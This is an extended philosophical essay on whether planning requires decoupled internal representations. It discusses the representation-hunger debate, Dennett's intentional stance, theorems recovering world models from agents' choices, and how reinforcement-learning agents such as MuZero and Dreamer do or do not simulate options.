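Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, granted that such robots had no representations, but objected that the robots faced only problems in which the world supplied a signal that could drive the behaviour. For example, a wall reflects sonar for as long as Allen has to avoid it. Other problems are "representation-hungry", because their targets either give off no usable signal or give off signals too varied to detect directly. Tomorrow's coffee is an example of the first kind of target, and the pope's belongings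 are an example of the second, since a ring, a robe and a staff share no look or sound that marks them as the pope's.

Clark and Toribio's animal example was macaques. The support of a high-ranking female often decides a macaque fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her, so it is wise not to fight them. Macaques avoid rivals they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming is over. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would have to mention stored knowledge of past grooming and some representation of the social hierarchy. They claimed that opponents of representation had overgeneralised from easy cases, but did not say that any other explanation was inconceivable.

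The example is weaker than it looks, because the rival is present when the macaque avoids it. Seeing the grooming could have taught the macaque to keep away when it sees that rival, and a learned response is still reactive control. The example would be stronger if macaques could also use what they had seen for another purpose, such as following the rival to find the female.

### Does absence make a difference?

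Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that a target's absence is in itself a reason to think a creature represents it. They describe someone who has walked around a sideboard in the hall for years. One day the sideboard is gone, but in the dark the person still follows the same curve. If the habit needed no representation while the sideboard was there, removing the sideboard can't have created one.

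A sceptic could object that the sideboard is a misleading example, because the habit was formed when the sideboard was present. Degenaar and Myin therefore turn to mental imagery, which is normally about absent things. On one view, imagining a scene means re-enacting part of what one does when looking at it. Some evidence supports this view. People who imagine an object tend to make the same eye movements as when they look at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. If seeing is an interaction with the world that requires no inner representation, imagining might require none either.

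A common inner response to many different signals doesn't necessarily represent what the signals have in common. Pushing a small piece of iron, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it can all make it move, but the movement doesn't represent these causes just because they all lead to it.

These arguments show that responding to something absent isn't enough for representation. Ganson and Artiga could accept this, since they find representation in responses to things that are present. But the arguments don't explain how a person chooses what to imagine. Degenaar and Myin mention that imagery, unlike perception, may be creative or under a person's control, but set this aside because it would require a separate argument. It is the most important difference for planning. A person who walks around a missing sideboard isn't comparing imagined alternatives, but someone choosing between two roads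 has to imagine one and then the other, and use the results to decide.

Chemero prefers to answer the challenge case by case. One of his examples is a model of imagined action by Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager (2002). They handed people rods of gradually increasing or decreasing length and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. A person's answer depended partly on their previous answers, and the pattern fitted equations for a system that settles into one of two stable states. The model explains how judgements shift from one trial to the next without including a representation of the reach. But the person was holding the rod and could see the object. Only the reach was absent, so the task is still very different from lying in bed planning tomorrow's journey.

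### Facchin's argument from the environment

A more recent reply, by Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, doesn't try to explain any of the hard cases. Facchin rejects representations himself, but aims only to show that the challenge depends on a false assumption. His argument has five steps:

1. Creatures often succeed at tasks whose targets are absent or too varied to detect directly, so they must have the information they need.
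2. By definition, the target doesn't supply that information in a form they can use directly.
3. It follows that they must represent the information internally only if, in general, the rest of the environment doesn't supply it either.
4. But the rest of the environment usually does supply it.
5. So success at such tasks gives no special reason to suppose that there are internal representations.

The second step is sound, and Facchin is right that there is a gap after it. He illustrates the fourth step with Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city, but she gets there using signs, metro maps, her phone and help from other people. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have searched, so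 they don't have to remember them. Robots with no memory can learn to solve certain mazes because their position relative to the walls preserves the information about which way to turn.

Facchin also uses the case of a neural network that distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo separates the two, so the targets count as too varied to detect directly. Yet a network with no hidden layer, meaning no units between input and output, can classify them with high accuracy. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in the activity of its hidden layers, so Facchin concludes that this network has no representations and that the echo contained enough information to classify the targets. The example fits varied targets but not absent ones, because the echo arrives while the network is classifying it.

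Facchin offers another explanation of the macaques. Close allies tend to forage and sleep near each other, and high-ranking monkeys often show their rank by obvious signals. A macaque could come to associate a rival with a powerful female because it often sees them together. This is plausible, although the association still has to persist in the macaque's brain when the rival turns up alone.

One objection is that signs don't explain why Benedetta follows the one for the metro and ignores the one for the toilets. She has to keep her destination in mind, or find it again in something she has written down. Facchin replies that the objection concerns her inner processes, whereas he is arguing only that the information is available. This reply is consistent with his limited aim, but it means that even if his argument succeeds, it leaves the hardest part of Benedetta's behaviour unexplained.

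The third step is the weakest. Facchin describes his fellow opponents of representation as holding that no cognitive process involves representations. To show that such a sweeping claim is premature, Clark and Toribio need only some cases in which the environment is unhelpful and the creature succeeds anyway, even if the environment is usually helpful.

Facchin's second defence is that the challenge has already been met. His opponents usually say that the signals reaching the eyes are ambiguous and that feedback from a moving body arrives too late to guide it. By their own standard, ordinary seeing and moving are therefore representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio granted that simple robots can see and move without representations, so they must accept that some representation-hungry tasks have been done without them. This is a fair objection to their definition, which covers too much.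 It doesn't help with planning, though, because a robot's ability to avoid walls doesn't show how it could choose between two roads it can't detect.

### Planning in a dark room

Suppose the person who has to cross the valley after heavy rain wakes at three in the morning in a dark, silent hotel room with no phone, map or paper. They work out that the lower road will be under water from about six, so they reject it. Then they remember that roadworks will close the upper road at eight, and decide to take it at seven.

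The traveller has succeeded at a task with absent targets, as the first two steps of Facchin's argument require, but nothing in the room supplies the missing information. The room would be the same if engineers had raised the lower road above the flood level last year, but a traveller who knew about that would have chosen the lower road. So something in the traveller must differ between the two cases and lead to a different decision. It can also be wrong, since the raised road might have collapsed overnight. That is good reason to call it a representation, and it is stimulus-decoupled.

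Facchin discusses similar cases, including dreams and unprompted memories. He regards them as exceptional, because people don't usually think in such barren surroundings, and he says that a few counterexamples can't rescue an assumption about what is generally true. He is right about the assumption, but anyone who denies all representation still has to explain how people can plan in dark rooms, however seldom they have to. Saying that the traveller once got the information from road signs and weather reports explains how they learned it, but not how they use it now, when the signs are out of sight.

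Degenaar and Myin suggest another possible answer but don't work it out. Sophisticated thinking may use only public symbols, such as words, and people who have mastered these may later exercise the skill with no representation outside or inside them. The traveller, for example, might be talking silently to themselves. But a silent sentence about the lower road that affects which road they take is hard to tell apart from an internal representation.

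The dispute may be partly about the word "representation". Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that an inner state can carry information and have a biological function without having content. Gualtiero Piccinini objects in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a blog post about their book, that cognitive scientists call such states representations, and asks whether "schmepresentations" would be more acceptable. Hutto replies in the comments that there is a real question about whether the states have conditions of satisfaction, meaning ways the world must be for them to be correct or fulfilled. By that measure the traveller's state seems to have content, since it is correct only if the lower road floods.

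Facchin's examples are still a useful warning. If an animal finds food that it hid months ago, it may be following landmarks or its own scent. To show that the animal uses a decoupled representation, an experimenter has to remove such cues or show that they make no difference.

### What they would say about an agent with a world model

Suppose an AI agent has learned a world model. Before every move, it uses the model to simulate several sequences of actions, with each step starting from the situation the model predicted for the step before. The agent then takes the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result.

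Ganson and Artiga would have good reason to call the model's internal states representations if training had shaped them to carry information the agent uses. But the same reason would apply to an agent that had no world model and turned each camera image directly into a movement. Ganson's test wouldn't separate the two agents, because both would do worse if the environment changed so that the images no longer indicated what they did in training, and the networks stayed the same. To say that only the agent with the world model had compared its options, Ganson and Artiga would need a further distinction, such as that between representations an agent can use offline and those it can't.

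Degenaar and Myin would have to say that the model's states don't become representations just because they concern future situations. If the agent can respond to its present situation without representing it, the model might also respond to a predicted situation without representing it. They would still have to explain how the agent's choice can depend on results that haven't happened.

While its world model is running, the agent receives nothing new from its environment. It must predict the effects of each action from its starting situation and what training has stored in the network. Facchin could begin by asking what help the agent gets from its surroundings, but that question is better suited to an agent that can keep notes, search files or look at the results of earlier attempts. Facchin couldn't dismiss these predictions as a rare exception either, because the agent makes them before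 every move.

He might still deny that the model represents anything. But if the world model has hidden layers whose activity varies with the predicted situation, he can't argue for this as he did with the sonar network. He borrowed that standard from his opponents and can reject it, but he would then need another account of what the activity does. An experimenter could investigate that without first settling what to call it, by altering the model so that it predicted a bad result for the action the agent was about to choose and leaving everything else the same. If the agent then chose a different action, the prediction helped determine its choice.

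## The case for judging by behavioural success

A well-known argument holds that what an agent does across many situations settles whether it thinks, and that what goes on inside it has no bearing. Its main source is Dennett's "True Believers" (1981). If the argument is right, there is little point in altering a prediction inside an agent to test whether it thinks.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we rely on what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants. Dennett often used chess programs as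 an example. Hardly anyone could predict a program's next move by tracing currents through its circuits, but a good player often can by assuming that it is trying to win.

Dennett holds that anything is a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. The predictions must go beyond what we already know. Describing a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there predicts nothing new about it. The strategy also works poorly for the wasp *Sphex*. Anyone who thinks she is checking her burrow will expect her to stop once she has checked it, but she may repeat the check.

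The rival to decoupling is the view that a system weighs its options if treating it as doing so predicts what it does across many new situations, whatever happens inside it. Dennett did not go this far, since he expected such a system to have internal representations and defined Popperian creatures by what happens inside them. In the view's favour, people credit one another with deliberation because of what they say and do, without examining anyone's brain. A test that required one particular mechanism might also exclude a creature just because it works differently from us.

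### A counterexample that nobody could have stored

A mathematical result from July 2026 is good evidence for this view. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two points close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, so another polynomial map can undo it.

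Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

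Checking this counterexample takes only a short calculation, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that the determinant of a map like this could have been a polynomial of degree 18. More than 1,300 coefficients had to cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

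Fable can't have memorised the formula, because nobody knew it. But the finished formula doesn't show how Fable found it. A natural explanation is that Fable tried several ideas and dropped the ones that failed, though it could have reached the same formula in other ways.

Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, which correspond to the three points with the same output. Nearby points don't share an output, because a small change in the cubic leaves it clear which root came from the linear part. A mathematical system might reach the counterexample by following this structure. It might also produce many structured guesses and use a calculator to reject the bad ones, or follow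 hints from the mathematicians using it. Guessing and checking would involve real hypothesis testing, but the calculator would do some of it.

A single success, however impressive, is also not the wide pattern of success that the intentional stance requires.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from the agent's choices alone.

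The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

Goals can have several steps and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of operations, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. The agent is allowed a failure rate of δ, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

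Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For *n* greater than 1, the observer can derive an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices, and the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door sticks and opens on seven pushes out of ten. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, both of which require pushing the door ten times. The agent achieves the first goal if the door opens at most *r* times, and the second if it opens more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals.

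When *r* is 0, a perfect agent bets that the door will open at least once. The observer then repeats the question with larger values of *r* until the agent switches. The agent will bet on "more than six", which wins about 65 per cent of the time, but not on "more than seven", because "at most seven" wins about 62 per cent of the time. The observer can infer from a switch at seven that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

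An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could still bet on "more than seven". That bet wins 38 per cent of the time, which is just over 60 per cent of the best possible chance of winning.

Each push uses two steps of the goal, one to reach and push the door and one for the result. The initial choice adds one more, so a goal with *k* pushes has a depth of 2*k* + 1. Substituting this for *n* in the formula gives √[*P*(1 − *P*) / (*k*(1 − δ))], which is the usual standard error for a proportion estimated from *k* trials, made larger by the agent's failures.

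| Depth of goals | Attempts | Failure rate | Largest error if *P* = 0.5 | Largest error if *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals reveals about as much as one that nearly matches the best possible rate on goals a tenth as long. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. At a depth of 101, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is larger than 0.01, so the agent might be acting as if the event never happens.

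The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent has to get through the door on its next move, it needs to know only that pushing works more often than pulling. It will push whether pushing works nine times out of ten or six times out of ten. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on all such immediate goals need not reveal anything about the size of any particular probability. With longer goals, the agent has to compare totals, so the size of each probability affects its choices.

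The method also recovered a fairly accurate model, on average, from agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. These agents acted in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and at every goal depth they failed completely at some goals. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Weaker assumptions and piecemeal models

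Several papers in 2026 extended the theorem or questioned its assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proved a version for agents that choose partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin before every bet would do at least half as well as possible, yet its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

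Cifuentes also noticed that, under the goals used in the proof, an agent can make a well-informed first choice, then wander at random and still do as well as any other agent. It will reach the door eventually, and the goals set no deadline. So the goals test whether the agent can judge which outcome is more likely, but not whether it can find an efficient route. That makes the theorem weaker evidence about planning than the reference to long-term goals might suggest.

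The original theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good performance on average. It also shows that simple bets can fail to distinguish agents with different degrees of confidence. An agent that gives an event a 60 per cent chance will bet on it, and so will an agent that gives it a 90 per cent chance. To tell them apart, an observer has to offer each a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If the lottery had a 75 per cent chance of winning, only the first agent would choose it.

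Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to using one failure rate for all goals. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess an agent's implied model one transition at a time. An agent that shops online might be accurate about what happens when it logs in but badly wrong about pages it seldom visits. Their procedure requires the true probability of each transition, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't discover how an unfamiliar one works.

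This is a more realistic picture of capable agents, and it complicates the rival view. If we treat an agent as weighing its options, we may predict its behaviour very well in one part of its environment and badly in another. In that case, there might be no single answer to whether it weighs its options.

### A model in the choices and a model in use

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is better than "need", which could suggest that the agent has to consult the model.

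Kelvin's tide predictor illustrates the difference. Suppose someone prints its predictions for the coming year in an almanac. A mathematician could analyse the printed heights and recover the frequencies of the oscillations that the machine combined, so the almanac contains much of the same information about the tides as the machine. But the almanac only lists heights that the machine calculated.

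The theorem applies to agents of both kinds. It makes no assumptions about how an agent produces its choices, so a huge table with an entry for every history and goal would meet its conditions if the entries were good enough. The observer recovers the model by asking about many hypothetical bets and comparing the answers, and the proof does not require the agent to do anything similar before it acts. Dickinson's rats, whose lever-pressing reflected the causes of food, raised much the same doubt.

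### Two agents and a blocked door

Suppose a building has seven rooms in a ring, in this order: hall, kitchen, pantry, workshop, porch, library and study. Two agents have to get from wherever they are to the workshop in as few moves as possible.

The first agent has a stored table with one move for each room. The second has a model of which rooms connect. Before each move, it traces both routes to the workshop in the model, counts the moves and chooses the shorter route. From the hall, it compares three moves through the kitchen with four through the study, and goes to the kitchen. The first agent also goes to the kitchen, because its table lists that move for the hall. The two agents make the same moves from every room, so their scores are equal.

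Now someone tells both agents, while they are in the hall, that the door between the pantry and the workshop is blocked.

| Room | Stored table, before and after | Model, before the message | Model, after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Kitchen | Kitchen | Study |
| Kitchen | Pantry | Pantry | Hall |
| Pantry | Workshop | Workshop | Kitchen |
| Study | Library | Library | Library |
| Library | Porch | Porch | Porch |
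| Porch | Workshop | Workshop | Workshop |

The second agent removes one connection from its model. The model no longer has a route through the kitchen, so the agent goes through the study and arrives in four moves. The first agent has no entry for the message, so it walks to the pantry and pushes at the blocked door indefinitely.

One fact about the door changes the right move in three rooms, including the hall, which is far from the door. The model stores that fact in one place, where it can affect all three choices. The table represents the door only through the moves themselves, so someone would have to correct each entry separately. If the first agent can learn by trial and error, it may eventually correct them itself. Failure at the door would change the pantry entry, then failures from the kitchen would change the kitchen entry, and so on back to the hall. After enough practice the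 two agents would score equally again, so only their first few attempts after the news reveal the difference.

The stored table does contain information about the building. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from the best possible policy for a single reward. If the observer starts with no idea where any action leads, they learn exactly *n* log *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For seven rooms and two directions, this is seven bits. A complete map would contain more, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

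An agent that can cope with the message must also store something about it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that have to do well in several environments without a label identifying the current one. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any successful agent is likely to pass through that state, then a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two. In this example, the state is the hall, and the two environments are the building with the door open and with the door blocked.

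But a very small difference in memory is enough. An agent could have two stored tables and a switch that selects the second one when the message arrives, and it would then go straight to the study without simulating anything. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can recover more from a richer memory, provided the memory contains enough to predict the results of many different one-step tests, but the switch alone doesn't meet that condition.

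A defender of the behavioural view can accept all of this. Blocking the door revealed the first agent's failure through its behaviour. Treating that agent as weighing its options gave the wrong prediction, so by the standard of the intentional stance it wasn't weighing them. The agent with two tables passes this test, but would fail if a different door were blocked. Perhaps, then, passing every such test would be enough to show that an agent weighs its options.

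### Block's giant lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that an agent could pass every behavioural test and still not be intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

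The usual reply is that nobody could build this table, because the number of entries grows too quickly. Each of the seven doors in the ring of rooms can be open or blocked, which gives 128 arrangements, and with six starting rooms the table would need 768 entries. A building with 300 doors has about 10^90 arrangements, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So an agent that can cope with any arrangement someone describes to it can't be looking up the answer.

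Block and his critics are partly answering different questions. Block uses his machine to argue about what intelligence is, so it only has to be conceivable. If a table that matched every answer wouldn't be thinking, then thinking can't just be giving those answers. His critics are asking what we can infer from behaviour in a world where memory is limited. In such a world, success across a wide range of cases is excellent evidence that an agent does something that takes less memory than looking up each case.

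However, ruling out the giant table still leaves many compact mechanisms besides simulating the consequences of actions. Suppose a third agent in the ring always heads for the workshop by the way that is normally shorter, and turns round if it meets a blocked door. This one short rule copes with any single blocked door. After the message, the agent would walk from the hall to the pantry, turn back and arrive after eight moves, when four would have been enough. It would do well in many buildings, and an observer who counted only successful arrivals might well conclude that it had a map.

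### Accurate predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, a network had to continue the route. Nearly every turn it produced was legal.

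The researchers then tested whether a network's choices fitted any one map. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for two routes to the same destination if both have reached the same junction, and should accept some continuations for one but not the other if they have reached different junctions. The networks often failed these tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from a network's choices included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

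This made little difference until the researchers forced the networks to take detours. At a detour rate of only 1 per cent, one network's proportion of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random journeys had better maps than those trained on shortest routes, probably because the random journeys included places that a sensible driver would avoid.

These findings don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a network that often gets lost after a detour isn't competent at the wide range of goals the theorem requires. But they show how easily someone could overestimate an agent's competence, since the network scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test of whether each turn was legal.

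In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues looked for a different fault in a transformer they had trained on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It could predict the planets' future positions very accurately. Kepler could also predict where planets would be, but Newton explained their orbits by a force that also governs falling apples. To find out whether the network's knowledge was more like Kepler's or Newton's, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but it did badly. The law of force that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

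A network trained on the board game Othello showed the same kind of shallowness. When it had to learn new tasks, it tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. Its original training had rewarded it for predicting legal moves, and the differences between those positions didn't matter for that.

Further training on a new task may not reveal knowledge that a network has but can't transfer. The orbit network might use something like gravitational force only when it predicts positions, much as Papineau thinks most animals store causal knowledge in habits. A representation of force that the network could use only to predict the next position would not be response-decoupled. So although Vafa and colleagues weren't testing for decoupling, their second method comes close to such a test, because it tests whether knowledge acquired for one purpose is available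 for another.

These networks were trained for single tasks, and larger general-purpose models may well do better. Still, the results show that accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of a coherent model. A defender of the behavioural view can again reply that detours and new tasks also test behaviour, so we should use harder tests.

On this view, an agent weighs its options if treating it that way predicts what it does across many new situations. This is difficult to apply because nobody can try all 10^90 arrangements of a building with 300 doors, so observers have to generalise from the few they can try. How an agent produces its choices is some of the best evidence about what it would do in the other arrangements. Someone who knew that the third agent in the ring was following a rule about turning round could predict its eight-move journey without blocking a door. Looking inside an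 agent is therefore useful even to someone who thinks that only behaviour matters in the end.

Two agents might respond equally well to every message about every door, one by simulating routes when the message arrives and the other by using shortcuts it acquired in training. The intentional stance treats them alike, which may be enough for predicting where they will go. The difference matters more to anyone asking whether an agent tried out its options before it acted, since only the first agent rejected a route because of where it would have led.

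## Reinforcement-learning agents: when the simulating happens, if it does

Some agents simulate several options before each move, and others act on what they learned in training. Both kinds usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A policy is the rule that turns an agent's current input and memory into an action.

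Model-free learning adjusts the policy using only the rewards that follow the agent's actions. If turning left in a certain corridor usually leads to a reward, the agent becomes more likely to turn left there, without having to learn what is round the corner. Model-based learning adds a world model, which the agent fits to its experience. The agent can run this model just before a move, to predict where each option would lead, or during training, to get extra practice. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that AI researchers call both uses planning. They use "decision-time planning" to mean choosing a move by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions.

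*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents the systems MuZero and Dreamer in a single framework because both learn an explicit model of how actions change the world. But MuZero simulates before every move, while Dreamer simulates only during training.

### MuZero's search

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaZero, used the rules of chess or Go to work out the position each move would lead to. MuZero had to learn its own substitute for the rules.

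MuZero first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible move, its model predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. At each step the model also predicts which moves are worth considering and how the game will turn out. MuZero uses these predictions to build a tree of possible continuations. The search returns most often to moves that have done well, so a move that looked strong at first is explored less once the search finds a good reply to it. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level this way, and did better than earlier programs on Atari video games.

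MuZero's search is a fairly pure form of offline hypothesis testing. MuZero proposes moves, works out their consequences internally, and drops the ones that lead to bad results. Its hidden states are stimulus-decoupled, because most of them represent positions that never occur on the board. The search also partly meets the restated version of Camp's criterion, because the board stays the same throughout and the search's earlier findings help determine which position it examines next.

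It is less clear that the hidden states are response-decoupled. Training required them only to yield good predictions of rewards, moves and results, not to match the board or the screen. In the paper's words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". A hidden state can therefore leave out anything that has no bearing on winning. If someone gave MuZero a different goal, such as losing on purpose or keeping both its knights no matter what, its model might lack the necessary information. Each hidden state can contribute to many different moves, but those moves all serve one goal, and Papineau's test requires at least two goals.

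Agents that plan with a learned model do not have to run it many times. A standard planner, the cross-entropy method, simulates a large batch of action sequences, keeps the best, generates a new batch similar to those, and repeats. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes RP1, an agent that learns how to improve a plan instead of following a fixed procedure. RP1 matched or beat existing planners at visual navigation, arm reaching and robotic manipulation, with a thousandth of the simulated runs that the cross-entropy method needed. It still tests plans against its model, but more of its skill comes from the learned rule for changing them. In principle, engineers could take this further, until an agent produced a good action at the first attempt without needing to consult a model.

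### Dreamer's imagined practice

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), has three neural networks. The world model predicts the outcome of each action, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

The actor learns entirely from imagined sequences, each starting from a situation in recorded play. The actor chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next situation and reward. This repeats for 16 steps, after which the critic estimates the remaining reward. Suppose the critic estimated a total reward of 4 from the starting situation, and an imagined sequence that begins with a left turn brings 6. Training then makes the left turn more likely in similar situations. If the sequence had brought only 3, training would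 have made the left turn less likely.

Hafner and his co-workers tested DreamerV3 on Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. To obtain a diamond, a player has to discover a series of 12 items, such as an iron pickaxe. The agent received rewards only for items in this series. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so 16 imagined steps cover less than a second of play, and even in training the agent never imagined the whole route to a diamond. The critic's estimates had to carry information about distant rewards back to earlier situations a little at a time. DreamerV3 discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value.

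DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that every trained DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of game time, and that none of the other algorithms tested found one. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier agent that learned from human play needed 720 processors for nine days.

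Both versions of the paper state that DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor, "without lookahead" in the words of the *Nature* article. During play, the world model still estimates the current situation by combining its previous state and the agent's last action with the new image, much as Grush's emulator combines a prediction with feedback. In training, the same model runs without new images, like an emulator with the gain set to zero. DreamerV3's world model can therefore run offline, but the agent never runs it that way to choose an action.

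Dreamer 4 used imagined sequences only in the last phase of its training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game. It first learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate useful parts of them, and finally to improve its policy through imagined play. During evaluation, the policy chose each action directly from the network's representation of recent images and actions.

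The researchers then ran 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on Google's language and vision model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Imagined practice made Dreamer 4 more successful and faster than a version that had only imitated people, with the largest gains at the hardest stages. But the researchers worked out the long-range plan for these games themselves, as a fixed list of tasks that guided the agent from one stage to the next.

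The world model is good enough for trying out actions. Human players using a keyboard and mouse completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, including building a wall and riding a boat. In principle, an agent could also try out actions in the model before choosing what to do in the real game.

Dreamer 4's representations are also better candidates for response-decoupling than MuZero's. The policy can use the world model's representations of a scene, but the current task can't affect them. The agent's predictions about a tree are therefore the same whether its task is to collect wood or to find iron. One representation can support actions for 20 different tasks, which is close to what Papineau requires. But the agent practised all 20 in training, so it could have learned a separate link for each task, like the rat that presses a lever when hungry and pulls a chain when thirsty.

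DreamerV3 offers a similar contrast with MuZero. When the researchers stopped different training signals from shaping its representations, they found that its success depended mainly on learning to reconstruct images and other inputs, and less on learning to predict reward. MuZero tries out its options before each move, using a model built around a single goal. The Dreamer agents therefore have more general models, but they don't use them to try out options before acting. Dreamer may come closer to thought if the main criterion is freedom from the response, but MuZero comes closer if it is trying out actions.

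### Chess without search

A chess network from Google DeepMind uses neither a world model nor search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make each estimate. It spent a twentieth of a second on each move, so the 15.3 billion estimates took 8,864 days of computing. The researchers then trained the network to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

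The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It couldn't have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

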